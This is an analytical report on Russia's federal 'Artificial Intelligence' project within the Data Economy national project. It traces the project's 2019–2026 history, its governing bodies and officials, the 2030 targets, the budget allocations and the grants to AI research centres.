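# Russia's federal project "Artificial Intelligence" in the Data Economy national project, 2025–2030

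## What the project is, where it came from and who runs it

The federal project "Artificial Intelligence" is Russia's main civilian budget programme for AI. It runs from 2025 to 2030 as one of nine parts of the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State". An earlier AI project of the same name ran from 2021 to 2024. The draft federal budget for 2027–2029 sets aside more than 35 billion rubles for the current project over three years (roughly $420 million at the exchange rate of November 2026), according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026).

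### From a presidential goal to a budget line

A national project is a multi-year government programme tied to development goals that the president sets by decree. It consists of federal projects, each with its own targets, funding and responsible officials. Officials set these out in a document called a passport, a word Russian also uses for a machine's specification sheet.

The current chain of planning documents starts with Decree 309 of 7 May 2024, in which Vladimir Putin set national goals up to 2030, with an outlook to 2036. The official project-management guidelines, *Порядок разработки национальных проектов, федеральных проектов и ведомственных проектов* (2025), require each national project to include the goals, indicators and tasks from the decree that it affects. Officials then divide the work among federal projects, and the federal budget law must include the money. The popular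 guide to the 2025–2027 budget, *Бюджет для граждан* (2024), also presents spending by national project and puts the Data Economy in the chapter on economic growth.

Several steps separate a budget allocation from the grants that companies receive. The first AI project illustrates them, and its passport, the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), is available in full. The passport set a target of supporting 569 small AI firms by 2024 and a sum for the budget line that included them. The government then had to issue a resolution in 2021 with the rules for the subsidy. Under those rules, the money would go to a state fund for small innovative enterprises, which would distribute it as grants. The ministry responsible for a target can therefore be a couple of steps removed from the people who hand out the money.

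### The first project, 2021–2024

The project goes back to Decree 490 of 10 October 2019, in which Putin approved a national AI strategy up to 2030. *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an English translation of the decree. Putin gave the government until 15 December 2019 to write a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" and include it in the national programme of the time, "Digital Economy of the Russian Federation". He also required a yearly progress report and allocations in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The 2019 strategy's goals were mostly qualitative, and amendments in February 2024 added the main numerical targets.

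The government missed the deadline, judging by the passport, which is part of the minutes of a commission meeting on 27 August 2020. Work was to start on 1 January 2021. The passport named Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko as curator, the cabinet member who oversees a project; Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, as head; and a department director in the same ministry as administrator.

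The plan totaled 36.3 billion rubles over four years, with 29.4 billion from the federal budget and 6.9 billion from off-budget sources (companies and other non-state partners). Three budget lines made up about two thirds of the total.

| Activity in the 2020 passport | Planned total, bn rubles | Of which off-budget | Planned result by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot projects testing AI in priority industries, through the Skolkovo Foundation | 10.3 | 5.0 | at least 50 pilots |
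| AI research centres | 7.3 | 1.6 | at least 6 centres supported each year |
| Grants for small firms and open-source developers, and an accelerator | 7.1 | none | 569 firms, 66 developers or teams, 580 accelerator projects |
| Whole project | 36.3 | 6.9 | |

Nearly all of the expected private money was in the first two lines, where companies had an obvious reason to pay, either to try out a system or as the industrial partner of a research centre. The rest of the passport includes degree programmes, retraining for schoolteachers, 111 technical standards, 115 hackathons and three specialised hardware systems for AI. Ministries were also to bring AI into their own work and the industries they supervise, and some of those targets were very ambitious. The transport target for 2024 was 5,000 driverless vehicles on public infrastructure, some also serving as mobile traffic-enforcement posts. The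 farming target was to use precision agriculture or AI livestock monitoring on a quarter of fields or farms.

One indicator in the earlier project's passport was the number of AI developers that had received state support under the project, with a planned value of 247 for 2021 and 1,199 for 2024. Each figure is the sum of the planned small-firm grants, accelerator places and pilots (140 + 100 + 7 for 2021, 569 + 580 + 50 for 2024). The government could therefore meet the target by handing out its own money on schedule, whatever happened to the firms. Anyone judging the current project will face the same problem. A firm that won a grant and also went through the accelerator would apparently be counted twice.

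Publications at top-ranked AI conferences are a better indicator, because outsiders decide which papers are accepted. The plan was to increase these from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024. The activity with this target had no budget; the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences were supposed to adjust research programmes they were already funding. The AI research centres had their own funding and a smaller target of 36 such papers in 2024.

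By about autumn 2024, the *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal listed 24.1 billion rubles in budget funding and 5.1 billion in off-budget funding for the project, together about a fifth less than the 2020 plan. The portal gives only these two totals, so they could be a revised plan or money already spent. The page also lists a new curator, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, and a new project manager, Grigory Borisenko.

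### The move into the Data Economy

The first project's term ended on 31 December 2024, and the Data Economy began at the start of 2025. The government of Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, lists the nine federal projects in English in digital.tatarstan.ru's *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project* (2026):

- Artificial Intelligence
- Domestic Solutions
- Applied Research and Advanced Development
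- Digital Public Administration
- Digital Platforms for Social Services
- Staff for the Digital Transformation
- Infrastructure for Internet Access
- Cybersecurity Infrastructure
- State Statistics

The AI project has kept its name and much of its character. Tatarstan's list of work areas includes support for AI start-ups and the adoption of AI in the economy and in government, and grants to AI research centres continue. The biggest change is in the projects around it. Russian-made software has its own project ("Domestic Solutions"), as do applied research, digital government and the training of IT staff, which includes free programming courses for school and college students. The first AI project included a good deal of training and government adoption. With separate projects for these areas, it is harder to tell what belongs to the AI project. If a ministry buys an AI system to sort its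 mail, the spending could plausibly fall under "Artificial Intelligence" or "Digital Public Administration". The AI project's budget is therefore a poor measure of total Russian state spending on AI, and probably too low.

In March 2024 the Big Data Association, an industry group, used slides by Gleb Shuklin (2024), *Что принесёт нам нацпроект Экономика данных*, to present the national project's structure as it was then being discussed. That version had one part for computing infrastructure and cloud services and another for quantum technologies. Neither heading is among the final nine federal projects. The work may have moved under other titles, but no federal project in the Data Economy is named for computing power. This matters because Russia has made large promises about computing power.

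The national project also involves levels of government below the federal ministries listed in the old programme. The news site www1.ru reported in *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* that federal bodies and regions now write their own AI adoption programmes within the project.

### Who decides and who does the work

When the Data Economy national project started, Grigorenko, who was also chief of the government staff, oversaw digital policy, and ministries ran the projects. Since then, the government and the president's office have added another layer of bodies almost every few months, and Grigorenko lost his job in October 2026.

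The first addition was the AI Development Centre, which the government set up in June 2025 on the basis of its Analytical Center, with Grigorenko coordinating. www1.ru describes it as a nationwide project office. Its main tasks are to select AI systems that already work somewhere, help other agencies and regions adopt them, and coordinate work between the state, business and regions. www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* reports that about ten systems were ready for wider use by the Centre's first session, including tools for geospatial analysis, document processing and answering citizens' appeals. Ildar Akhmetov, who heads the Centre, said its job was to promote specific solutions as well as analyse them. Regional participants complained that they lacked data-processing capacity.

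Putin was not satisfied. The law firm KKMP summarised his remarks in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*: the government already had an analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry, but it did not have the administrative resources to manage the industry. He wanted a headquarters that could set tasks, get them done and check the result. (He was probably talking about the AI Development Centre, although www1.ru places that body under the government's Analytical Center.)

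Putin created the headquarters in February 2026 as a presidential commission on AI. Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, became its co-chairs. The seniority of its members shows how much influence it was meant to have. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), they include the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development, the director of the FSB security service, and German Gref, head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and the regions, and is responsible for analysing the risks and threats that AI creates. It held its second meeting in July, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026).

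On 6 March 2026 the government set up its own subcommittee, also under Grigorenko. It is the more practical of the two bodies. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026) lists its tasks, which include choosing where to introduce AI first, writing criteria for what counts as a Russian AI model, planning data centres and working out measures of state support. The federal project is one of the main channels for that support.

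Putin had also told regional leaders to set up AI commissions by 1 June 2026. By 12 November all 89 regions had one, according to Moscow Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России* (2026). Russia's official count of 89 includes the parts of Ukraine it has annexed.

On 22 October 2026 Putin released Grigorenko, who had been central to the project, from both his government posts, as RIA Novosti reported in *Путин освободил Григоренко от должности вице-премьера* (2026). Eight days later Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin gave the digital portfolio to Chernyshenko, as the trade publication CNews reported in *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026). The portfolio includes state policy on the adoption of AI, according to Stanislav Mamrov (2026) in *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России*. On 18 November Mishustin confirmed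 Chernyshenko as curator of the Data Economy and its federal projects. *Чернышенко будет курировать нацпроект "Экономика данных"* (2026), from the business news agency PRIME, lists "Artificial Intelligence" among them. Chernyshenko was also curator of the project's predecessor in 2020.

The leadership of the two coordinating bodies changed on 26 November. Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the presidential commission in place of Grigorenko, as Anton Balakirev (2026) reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в состав комиссии по вопросам ИИ вместо Григоренко*. Chernyshenko also took over the government's AI subcommittee, according to Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). He presumably now oversees the AI Development Centre too.

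It is less clear which official now heads the AI project itself. The Ministry of Economic Development ran the first AI project, and its minister and the minister of digital development both sit on the presidential commission and the government subcommittee. Kommersant's *Мишустин утвердил кураторов и руководителей нацпроектов* (2026), on the announcement of 18 November, lists the minister and several deputies as heads of individual transport projects, but for the Data Economy it names only the curator.

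Chernyshenko inherits the project while the policies around it are still changing. His office said on 12 November that the government would soon update the national AI strategy, from which the project takes its targets. On 24 November Mishustin said that a draft national plan for adopting AI across the economy was ready, according to RIA Novosti's *В России подготовили проект национального плана внедрения ИИ в экономику* (2026). Either document could lead to another rewrite of the project's passport.

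### The current passport

That passport is the obvious document to check this account against, but it is hard to find. A web search turns up the 69-page passport from 2020 but no full text of the one for 2025–2030. The government may have published it, but in practice outsiders have to work out what the project involves from budget documents, the strategy, press releases and officials' remarks.

With the 2020 passport, anyone can match a sum of money to a promised result, or notice that an indicator mostly counts the project's own grants. By the end of 2025, the national project's first year, Russia had achieved 99.91% of its targets, according to Tatarstan's page on the project. That figure may well be accurate, but a reader without the national project's passports cannot tell which targets it includes, how officials weighted them, or how many a ministry meets by paying out its budget on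 time.

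## The targets and how they follow from the 2024 strategy

On 15 February 2024 Putin signed Decree 124, which amended the National AI Development Strategy and gave it numerical targets for 2030. The 2019 version had no budget or concrete deadlines, as CSET pointed out in *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019).

### What Decree 124 changed

Sanctions were one reason for the rewrite. According to the state news agency TASS, the problems listed in the decree include limits that "unfriendly" countries had put on access to AI technology, a shortage of data-processing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products and a lack of skilled people.

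When Putin announced the new edition of the strategy in November 2023, he put broader research on generative AI and large language models first, Interfax reported in *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. The updated strategy's key tasks included more computing power, advanced development work and stronger research teams, according to *Искусственный интеллект в России: технологии и рынки* (Gokhberg, Turovets and Vishnevskiy, 2025). All three work at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university that produces many of the statistics on Russian AI.

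The 2024 decree also changed the definitions, mainly by adding "large generative models" and "artificial intelligence model". DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal notice on the decree, also lists "dataset" and "strong artificial intelligence" as new, but Putin's 2019 decree, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации*, already had a definition of a dataset and a passage on strong AI (a system that can solve varied tasks and adapt as a person does).

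The definition of AI also changed slightly. In 2019 it was a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, including self-learning, with results at least comparable to a person's. The amended text, reproduced in *Искусственный интеллект в России: разработка и применение* (Rudnik, Abashkin, Abdrakhmanova et al., 2025), omits self-learning and explicitly allows for results better than a person's. Both versions count infrastructure and software as part of AI, which affects how spending statistics should be read. Equipment was the largest cost of adopting AI in Rudnik and colleagues' survey of organisations, so a company's "AI spending" may be mostly on computers.

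A revised version of the later AI bill dropped another of the strategy's terms, "trusted" AI, in June 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). Officials had planned to apply the label to models that government bodies and critical infrastructure could use. The revised bill kept "sovereign" and "national" models, which Russian legal entities must develop and which must process requests and store data in Russia. The final law, published in July, sets a minimum of one billion parameters for a large foundation model (Interfax, 2026). This threshold is low, since some models of this size can run on a phone.

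### The 2030 targets

The table lists the main 2030 targets except the one for computing power. TASS reported the figures for services, graduates and trust from the decree. The figures for industry readiness come from Alexander Averyanov's dissertation summary *Совершенствование методологии стратегирования сферы искусственного интеллекта инновационной экономики России* (2025), which describes the target as a government goal. The 2030 figure for the economic effect comes from the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). The growth rates are compound averages, and the last column is a judgement based on the programmes described below.

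| Target | Starting value | 2030 value | Average pace needed | Apparent owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of AI development and operation services | 12 bn rubles (2022) | at least 60 bn | 22% a year | AI project, in part |
| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 (2022) | 15,500 | 23% a year | AI project and the science ministry |
| Citizens' trust in AI | 55% (2022) | at least 80% | 3 points a year | none visible |
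| Readiness of industries to adopt AI | up to 30% (recent estimate) | 95% | | ministries and regions |
| Economic effect of AI | over 1 trn rubles (official claim, 2024) | up to 11.2 trn | about 50% a year | none visible |

The services target looks like the easiest to meet. Inflation will help if the 60 billion rubles are in current prices, and demand has been growing quickly. HSE's *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (Dranev, Kuchin and Miryakov, 2025) estimates that organisations' spending on AI rose from 145.7 billion rubles in 2023 to 203.2 billion in 2024, a 39% increase, and puts 2025 spending at 257.5 billion.

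Those sums are also many times larger than the decree's 12 billion for 2022. The services in the decree must be a narrow slice of the market, and other estimates cover even more. The Big Data Association put the combined market for big data and AI at 433 billion rubles in 2024, Vadim Ferenets (2025) reported in *Банковское обозрение*. The analytics company Smart Ranking expected an AI market of up to 1.9 trillion in 2025, according to www1.ru's *Российский рынок ИИ в 2025 году может вырасти до 1,9 трлн рублей* (2025). Smart Ranking put Yandex's AI revenue alone at 500 billion rubles in 2024, and market participants objected that the estimate might be too high because AI is not the main business of the companies counted. With so many estimates available, an official could choose one that shows success in 2030, so it is important to keep to the decree's own measure.

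### From the strategy to the project

On paper, the targets pass from the strategy through the national development goals and a government-wide plan to the project's passport. According to Jeremy Werner (2024) in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy*, Decree 124 set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI development in another programme. This was presumably the national project that officials were then drafting. Decree 309 set the national goals in May 2024, and the government turned them into the *Единый план по достижению национальных целей развития Российской Федерации до 2030 года* (the Unified Plan).

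AI appears in the Unified Plan under the national goal of technological leadership. Target 6.1 is to make Russia technologically independent and create new markets in fields ranging from the bioeconomy to space. Section 6.1.5 covers both AI and the data economy. It starts on page 260 and the next section starts on page 261, so it is shorter than the sections on food security (about six pages) and drones (about four).

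The seventh national goal is the digital transformation of government, the economy and social services. Its first target is "digital maturity" by 2030, which means automating most transactions on shared platforms for each sector. AI could help with that, but a ministry could also automate many transactions with ordinary software, so progress on digital maturity is weak evidence of progress on AI.

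Averyanov compared federal, regional and sectoral documents with the AI strategy and found them inconsistent with one another. He recommends a hierarchy in which each document implements the provisions of the one above it. He has first-hand knowledge of the system because he used his research in a forecast of AI staffing needs funded by the first AI project.

The tools planned for the current project give the best idea of which targets it has taken on. Anastasia Saprykina's slides *Политика и управление в области ИИ в высшем образовании и науке* (2024) list them:

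- grants for degree programmes, including ones for particular industries
- subsidies for datasets and computing capacity
- grants for developing and introducing AI products
- research grants
- subsidies for training civil servants and managers
- hackathons

The project can clearly influence the number of graduates, and product grants should increase sales of AI services somewhat. Industry readiness depends more on ministries and regions, which write their own adoption programmes. Nobody seems to be responsible for public trust. The 2019 strategy attributed low trust partly to people not understanding how AI reaches its results. Some of the AI research centres work on explainability, but their papers seem unlikely to raise trust by 25 points in a national poll.

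The consultancy Kesarev found in *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025) that the project's own indicators follow a logic of "catch-up development" and are partly meant to offset sanctions, falling venture investment and emigration. The economic development ministry seems to share this view. Its slides *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России* (2026) place Russia with India, the EU, South Korea and Japan among the countries trying to catch up with the United States and China. But every target in the table compares Russia with its own past, so Russia could reach all of them and still fall further behind.

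### A worked example: graduates

The graduate target is the easiest to follow from definition to result. In November 2023, HSE surveyed all universities about degrees with AI as their main subject and degrees in other subjects that contain an AI module. Rudnik and colleagues report 3,800 graduates from AI degrees in 2023 and 64,600 from degrees with a module.

The target of 15,500 graduates only makes sense if it counts AI degrees alone. If AI modules are included, Russia already had more than four times that number by 2023. The number of graduates with AI degrees rose by roughly 27%, from about 3,000 in 2022 to 3,800 in 2023. It needs to grow by about 22% a year from there to reach the target by 2030, so in 2023 Russia was slightly ahead of schedule.

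The first AI project contributed to this. Saprykina's slides list 122 new AI degree programmes since 2021, with 8,235 students by June 2024. Sixteen universities with grants developed the programmes, and 88 regional partners joined them. The bachelor's courses admitted their first students in 2023. Russian bachelor's degrees normally take four years, so the number of graduates should rise sharply around 2027. But even if all 8,235 students graduated in a single year, they would meet only about half of the 2030 target.

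Even 15,500 graduates a year would probably not be enough. Dranev and colleagues project that the number of AI specialists in Russia will grow from 74,700 in 2025 to 186,600 in 2030, an increase of about 112,000. If graduate numbers rise steadily towards the target, universities will produce around 54,000 AI graduates from 2026 to 2030. Even if all of them stayed in Russia and worked in the field, about half of the increase would have to come from people who retrained or took other degrees.

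None of this measures quality. A university can rename a computer science course as an AI course, and the shortage of teachers gives it a reason to do so. In her slides, Saprykina mentions both that shortage and the high cost of new courses, and proposes a yearly expert review of whether the programmes meet employers' needs. Such a review would probably be more informative than the headcount.

### The trillion-ruble effect

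Officials most often justify AI policy by its "economic effect". In May 2024 Dmitry Chernyshenko said that AI had already brought the economy more than 1 trillion rubles and that the figure would exceed 11 trillion by 2030, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. In the remarks TASS reported, he did not explain how the figures were calculated or say whether they were annual or cumulative.

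HSE's forecast is the closest thing to a published method. Dranev and colleagues define the effect as the increase in value added across industries, meaning what companies produce minus what they buy in. They estimate it at 11.6 trillion rubles in 2030, very close to the official figure, and 46.5 trillion in 2035. The calculation uses survey data that HSE collected in 2024 under the first AI project, so the state's AI programme paid for data behind the main estimate of AI's value. This is a good reason to want a second estimate from another source, though it doesn't make this one wrong.

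The forecast looks optimistic on a rough check. Dranev and colleagues expect organisations to spend 765 billion rubles on AI in 2030. An effect of 11.6 trillion rubles would mean about 15 rubles of extra value added for every ruble spent that year. By 2035 the ratio would be almost 26 to 1. Some of the benefit will come from earlier spending, and cheap tools can save a lot of labour, but these are extraordinary returns for a whole economy. If such returns were typical, companies would have little need for grants to adopt AI. In the HSE survey, both organisations that used AI and those that didn't named high cost as the main barrier to adopting it.

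Averyanov cites a different kind of estimate, 4 to 7 trillion rubles by 2028, which combines higher revenue and lower costs. Revenue is a poor guide to the effect on the economy, because a bank may gain customers by taking them from another bank. He also cites a government goal for AI to contribute at least 6% of GDP by 2030, and doubts that current measures are enough to reach it.

Dmitry Grigorenko, who was still overseeing the Data Economy in November 2025, was among the sceptics. At a forum that month, Stanislav Bliznyuk, the head of T-Bank, asked about tax breaks for AI like those the IT industry has. Grigorenko told him to learn to measure the results in money, since otherwise it was "impossible to choose", according to Ferenets. Mishustin also discussed the subject with companies behind closed doors. The press reported the conclusion that the state could not move forward with AI in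 government until it knew what the technology was for and how to assess the results, because it had no money to spend on chasing hype. A year and a half earlier, Chernyshenko had put the benefits at over a trillion rubles.

Viktor Tarnavsky, T-Bank's director of AI, said at about the same time that AI in the bank's operations was worth tens of billions of rubles a year, and that the long-term effects were much larger. A bank is well placed to know this, because it can compare the cost of handling a call or a loan application with and without AI. But T-Bank also has an obvious interest in reporting a large number while its chief executive is asking for tax breaks. Even if the figure is accurate, T-Bank is one of the country's most advanced users of AI, and it would take dozens of companies with gains that large to reach a trillion rubles.

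### Reported results

The last results of the first AI project exceeded its publication targets. In 2024, Russian researchers published 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals against a plan of 90, according to the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. They also had 111 papers at top AI conferences, more than the 90 in the 2020 passport.

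This may be hard to keep up. In its 2026 slides, the economic development ministry complains that most top conferences restrict Russian scientists. It also says that world AI rankings are not objective and that Russia should develop its own frameworks. The complaint about access may well be fair, but if Russia replaces outside measures with its own, it will lose the few indicators that officials can't influence.

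The headline results for 2025 and 2026 cover the whole national project, so they show little about AI. Russia reportedly achieved 99.91% of the project's targets in 2025. digital.tatarstan.ru's *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project implemented in Tatarstan* (2026) gives a growth rate of 119.9% for investment in domestic IT products in the first quarter of 2026, which in Russian statistical usage probably means a rise of 19.9%.

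The ministry's slides list 13 AI research centres. Six started in 2023 and work on industrial topics such as transport and health care, and seven started in 2025 and do fundamental research. The number of AI scientists has more than doubled, though the ministry still considers it extremely small compared with the numbers in the ten main competitor countries. The ministry also blames some of the problems on domestic rules, including a 70-day approval process for foreigners who take part in Russian AI research and proposals to certify every AI model.

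Adoption figures depend heavily on whom researchers survey. In January 2026 the consultancy Yakov and Partners and Yandex reported, from a survey of 150 technical directors, that 71% of large Russian companies used generative AI in at least one business function, according to AK&M's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026). A company with a single customer service chatbot would count. Gokhberg and colleagues found that demand for AI came mainly from big business and was otherwise patchy.

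The government has its own survey of companies and executive bodies, which Grigorenko announced in 2024. According to HSE, the strategy's indicators are calculated from the survey's data. Outsiders could settle many of these arguments if the government published the results every year with the questionnaire.

### The 2026 instructions and the adoption plan

Putin issued a list of instructions on AI, number Pr-22, on 3 January 2026. They followed AI Journey, the conference that Sberbank had held in November. The economic development ministry's slides cite two of the points: one on using research results in technology foresight (a structured attempt to work out which research directions will matter), and one on bilateral cooperation with other countries. The ministry's foresight exercise involved 270 scientists from 36 countries. It produced five directions for the newer research centres:

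- architectures, learning algorithms and mathematics
- foundational generative models
- safety, trust and explainability
- decision-making and AI agents
- elements of strong AI

These two instructions concern research and diplomacy, and neither has a number in the slides. Putin then turned to adoption. In April he met officials and IT companies at the Kremlin, mainly to discuss how to introduce AI faster and build a lasting domestic technological base (Business Magazine, *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development*, 2026).

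The national adoption plan, still a draft in late November, could fill the largest gap in the current system by making specific ministries responsible for industry readiness and the economic effect. To do so, it would need a baseline and a data source for each industry. Ideally, people outside the government would also be able to repeat the calculation of the economic effect.

The coming update of the strategy may also change the 2030 targets, with four years to go. Revising them would be reasonable, since officials chose the 2022 baselines before generative AI had spread through Russian companies. But a revision could quietly remove the targets that Russia is likely to miss. The simplest safeguard would be to keep publishing the 2024 indicators alongside any new ones.

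## The budget and what it pays for

The state set aside about 7.7 billion rubles for the AI project in 2025 and 9.15 billion in 2026. Under the draft budget from autumn 2026, funding falls slightly in 2027 and then rises to 13.6 billion by 2029. Russia adopts a three-year federal budget each year and revises the figures for the later years in the next one, so 2026 and 2027 already have more than one official figure.

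| Year | In the 2025–2027 budget, bn rubles | Latest figure, bn rubles | Status of the latest figure | Share of the Data Economy | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.7 | 7.7 | enacted | 5.7% | $92m |
| 2026 | 10.0 | 9.15 | revised allocation | 5.4% | $109m |
| 2027 | 8.8 | 8.7 | draft | 5.9% | $103m |
| 2028 | | 12.9 | draft | 7.9% | $154m |
| 2029 | | 13.6 | draft | 8.5% | $162m |
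| 2030 | | none yet | | | |

The older figures come from a bar chart in the popular guide to the 2025–2027 budget. The chart is hard to read, but these figures appear to be the ones for AI, and the columns add up to the right totals. CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026) gives the revised 2026 figure and the later totals for the national project, and RIA Novosti gives the AI figures for 2028 and 2029. Next autumn's budget will be the first to include 2030, when the strategy's targets fall due.

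The table omits actual spending because the finance ministry's regular updates report only on whole national projects. The AI project could have spent noticeably less than its allocation without the updates showing it.

The dollar figures use a rate of 84 rubles, roughly that of November 2026. The finance ministry's *Бюджет для граждан 2026–2028* (2025) assumed 92.2 rubles to the dollar for 2026, which would make the 2026 allocation worth $99 million. The ruble had strengthened to 78.2 by the end of 2025, according to *Russian economy in 2025* (2026), and at that rate the allocation would be worth $117 million.

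If prices rise by 4% a year, as the ministry forecast, the purchasing power of the project's budget will fall by about 9% between 2026 and 2027. By 2029 it will be about 50% higher than in 2025, compared with a nominal increase of 77%.

### The much larger first plan

The digital ministry's November 2023 plan for the national project, reproduced in Shuklin's slides, was far bigger, at almost 1.6 trillion rubles for 2025–2030. AI was to get 389 billion rubles, or 24% of the total, nearly as much as digital infrastructure, the largest item.

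Spread evenly, the 2023 plan would have provided about 65 billion rubles a year. The latest figures for 2025–2029 total about 52 billion, around a sixth of what the 2023 plan would have provided over the same five years at that rate.

The national project as a whole shrank much less. In February 2024 Putin promised it at least 700 billion rubles over six years. The latest allocations for the first five years already come to about 776 billion, so the government is on course to keep that promise in nominal terms. But AI's share has fallen from 24% to about 7%. At 24%, it would be getting about 190 billion rubles.

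The comparison is rough because the 2023 figure may have included work that other federal projects now fund, or money from outside the federal budget. Still, a lot of spending would have to have moved elsewhere to explain a gap this large. I suspect that most of the 389 billion was a ministry's initial request that the finance ministry never approved.

### How it compares with other spending

In the 2025 budget, the AI project ranked sixth in funding among the Data Economy's nine federal projects. "Digital Public Administration" got 63.4 billion rubles, about eight times as much as the AI project, and the internet access project got 23.3 billion.

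The AI project gets 0.02% of planned federal spending for 2026, which was about 44 trillion rubles. The separate national project for drones was to get 26 billion rubles that year, nearly three times as much as AI. For 2027, Anastasia Chikalo (2026), in *На финансирование нацпроектов направят почти 20% бюджетных расходов*, puts the cost of all national projects at 6.4 trillion rubles, most of it for the "Family" project. The AI project's share of that total is about 0.14%.

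CNews reported in October that the draft budget for 2027–2029 also includes 99 billion rubles for Roskomnadzor, the agency that regulates the internet and the media. Of this, 68 billion is for maintaining systems that control the internet, nearly twice what the state plans to spend on its main AI programme.

The project's 2025 allocation equals about 3% of what HSE expected Russian organisations to spend on AI that year. That is too little to fund adoption across the economy, but the project can pay for things that companies underfund, such as basic research and teaching, or try to get companies to spend more of their own money.

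### The autumn 2026 revision

In October 2026 the government cut planned funding for the Data Economy in 2026–2028 by about 28 billion rubles, according to CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026), which cites Kommersant. Funding for digital public administration and network infrastructure rose by 48.6 billion over the same period, so the rest of the national project must have lost roughly 77 billion. The digital ministry described the reduction as a routine update of spending plans for the new three-year budget.

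The cut to the Data Economy may have been larger than 28 billion rubles, which is the difference between the 507.9 billion in the autumn 2025 draft budget for 2026–2028 and the 479.6 billion that the latest figures add up to. The finance ministry later amended the draft to add 44.6 billion for communications satellites, as www1.ru reported in *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025). If the final law kept that money, the cut from the law was closer to 73 billion.

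The 44.6 billion rubles added to the Data Economy were for spacecraft, including six "Express" satellites, not for AI. This is a good reason to look at the AI line separately from the national project's total.

The government seems to have made only small cuts to AI funding over the past two years. The 2025–2027 budget planned 18.8 billion rubles for 2026 and 2027 together, and the latest figure is 17.8 billion. But most of the promised growth is in 2028 and 2029, and the government will revise the figures for those years at least once before they begin. Such revisions have already reduced the 2026 figure by 8.5%.

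There may be more money on the way. On 17 November Vedomosti reported in *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) that the authorities might raise the project's budget by 60%, with priority for introducing Russian neural networks in different industries. What this means depends on the base:

- If the rise applies only to 2027, that year's budget would go from 8.7 to about 13.9 billion rubles.
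- If it applies to all three years of the draft, the total would go from 35.2 to about 56 billion.

It's also possible that the 60% partly describes growth that was already planned, since the draft raises the yearly sum by 57% between 2027 and 2029. As of early December, it is unclear which explanation is right, or whether the final budget law includes an increase. Even on the most generous reading, the project would get far less than under the 2023 plan.

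### Where the money goes: seven research centres

Funding for the AI research centres is the easiest to trace from the budget to the recipient. The Ministry of Economic Development has held three grant competitions for the centres. The third, in 2025, selected the seven that do fundamental research.

Skoltech, a technology university in Moscow and one of the winners, announced the terms in June 2025 (Skoltech, 2025). Each centre would get about 301 million rubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, and its industrial partners would have to contribute at least 30% of the budget every year. The Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments supervises the competition.

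| Third-wave centres | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant per centre, m rubles | 301 | 375 |
| Seven grants, bn rubles | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Share of the AI project's allocation | 27% | 29% |

So seven organisations get over a quarter of the project's money. In 2026, partners should contribute at least 113 million rubles per centre if the 30% is a share of the grant, or 161 million if it is a share of the centre's whole budget. Either way, the ministry is asking for a larger share than in the 2020 passport, under which off-budget sources were to cover 22% of the cost of the research centres.

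The co-funding rule also favours universities that already work with a large bank or manufacturer, because they can raise the money fairly easily. A strong mathematics group without such ties will struggle, even though the third wave is supposed to be about fundamental work. The rule's advantage is that a company paying over 100 million rubles a year will probably notice if a centre produces nothing useful, although companies are better at judging a tool they could use next year than a new learning algorithm.

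The centres' research subjects, from generative models to elements of strong AI, are very ambitious for their budgets. A centre has around $6 million a year, including its partners' money. That is enough for a good research group and some computing time, but far too little to train a model that competes with those of the leading American and Chinese companies, so the centres will have to work on methods, smaller models and theory.

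It's too early to say much about the centres' results. They have had about a year and a half, but they didn't learn that they had won until around the middle of 2025, which left them half a year to use the first grant. The strong publication figures for 2024 can't be credited to the centres, which didn't exist yet. A public target for conference papers, like the one for centres under the first AI project, would be a reasonable start, although a paper count is a crude way to judge work on topics such as AI safety or explainability.

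The terms Skoltech announced cover 2025 and 2026. If the ministry continues all seven grants at the 2026 level, they will take 30% of the smaller 2027 budget. That would leave a bit less for everything else, unless the increase Vedomosti reported goes through.

### The other spending lines

After funding the seven grants, the project has about 6.5 billion rubles left for 2026. That money presumably goes to the measures planned in 2024, mainly grants for AI products and degree programmes, subsidies for datasets and computing capacity, and training for civil servants. The six research centres that started in 2023 may also be getting some of it.

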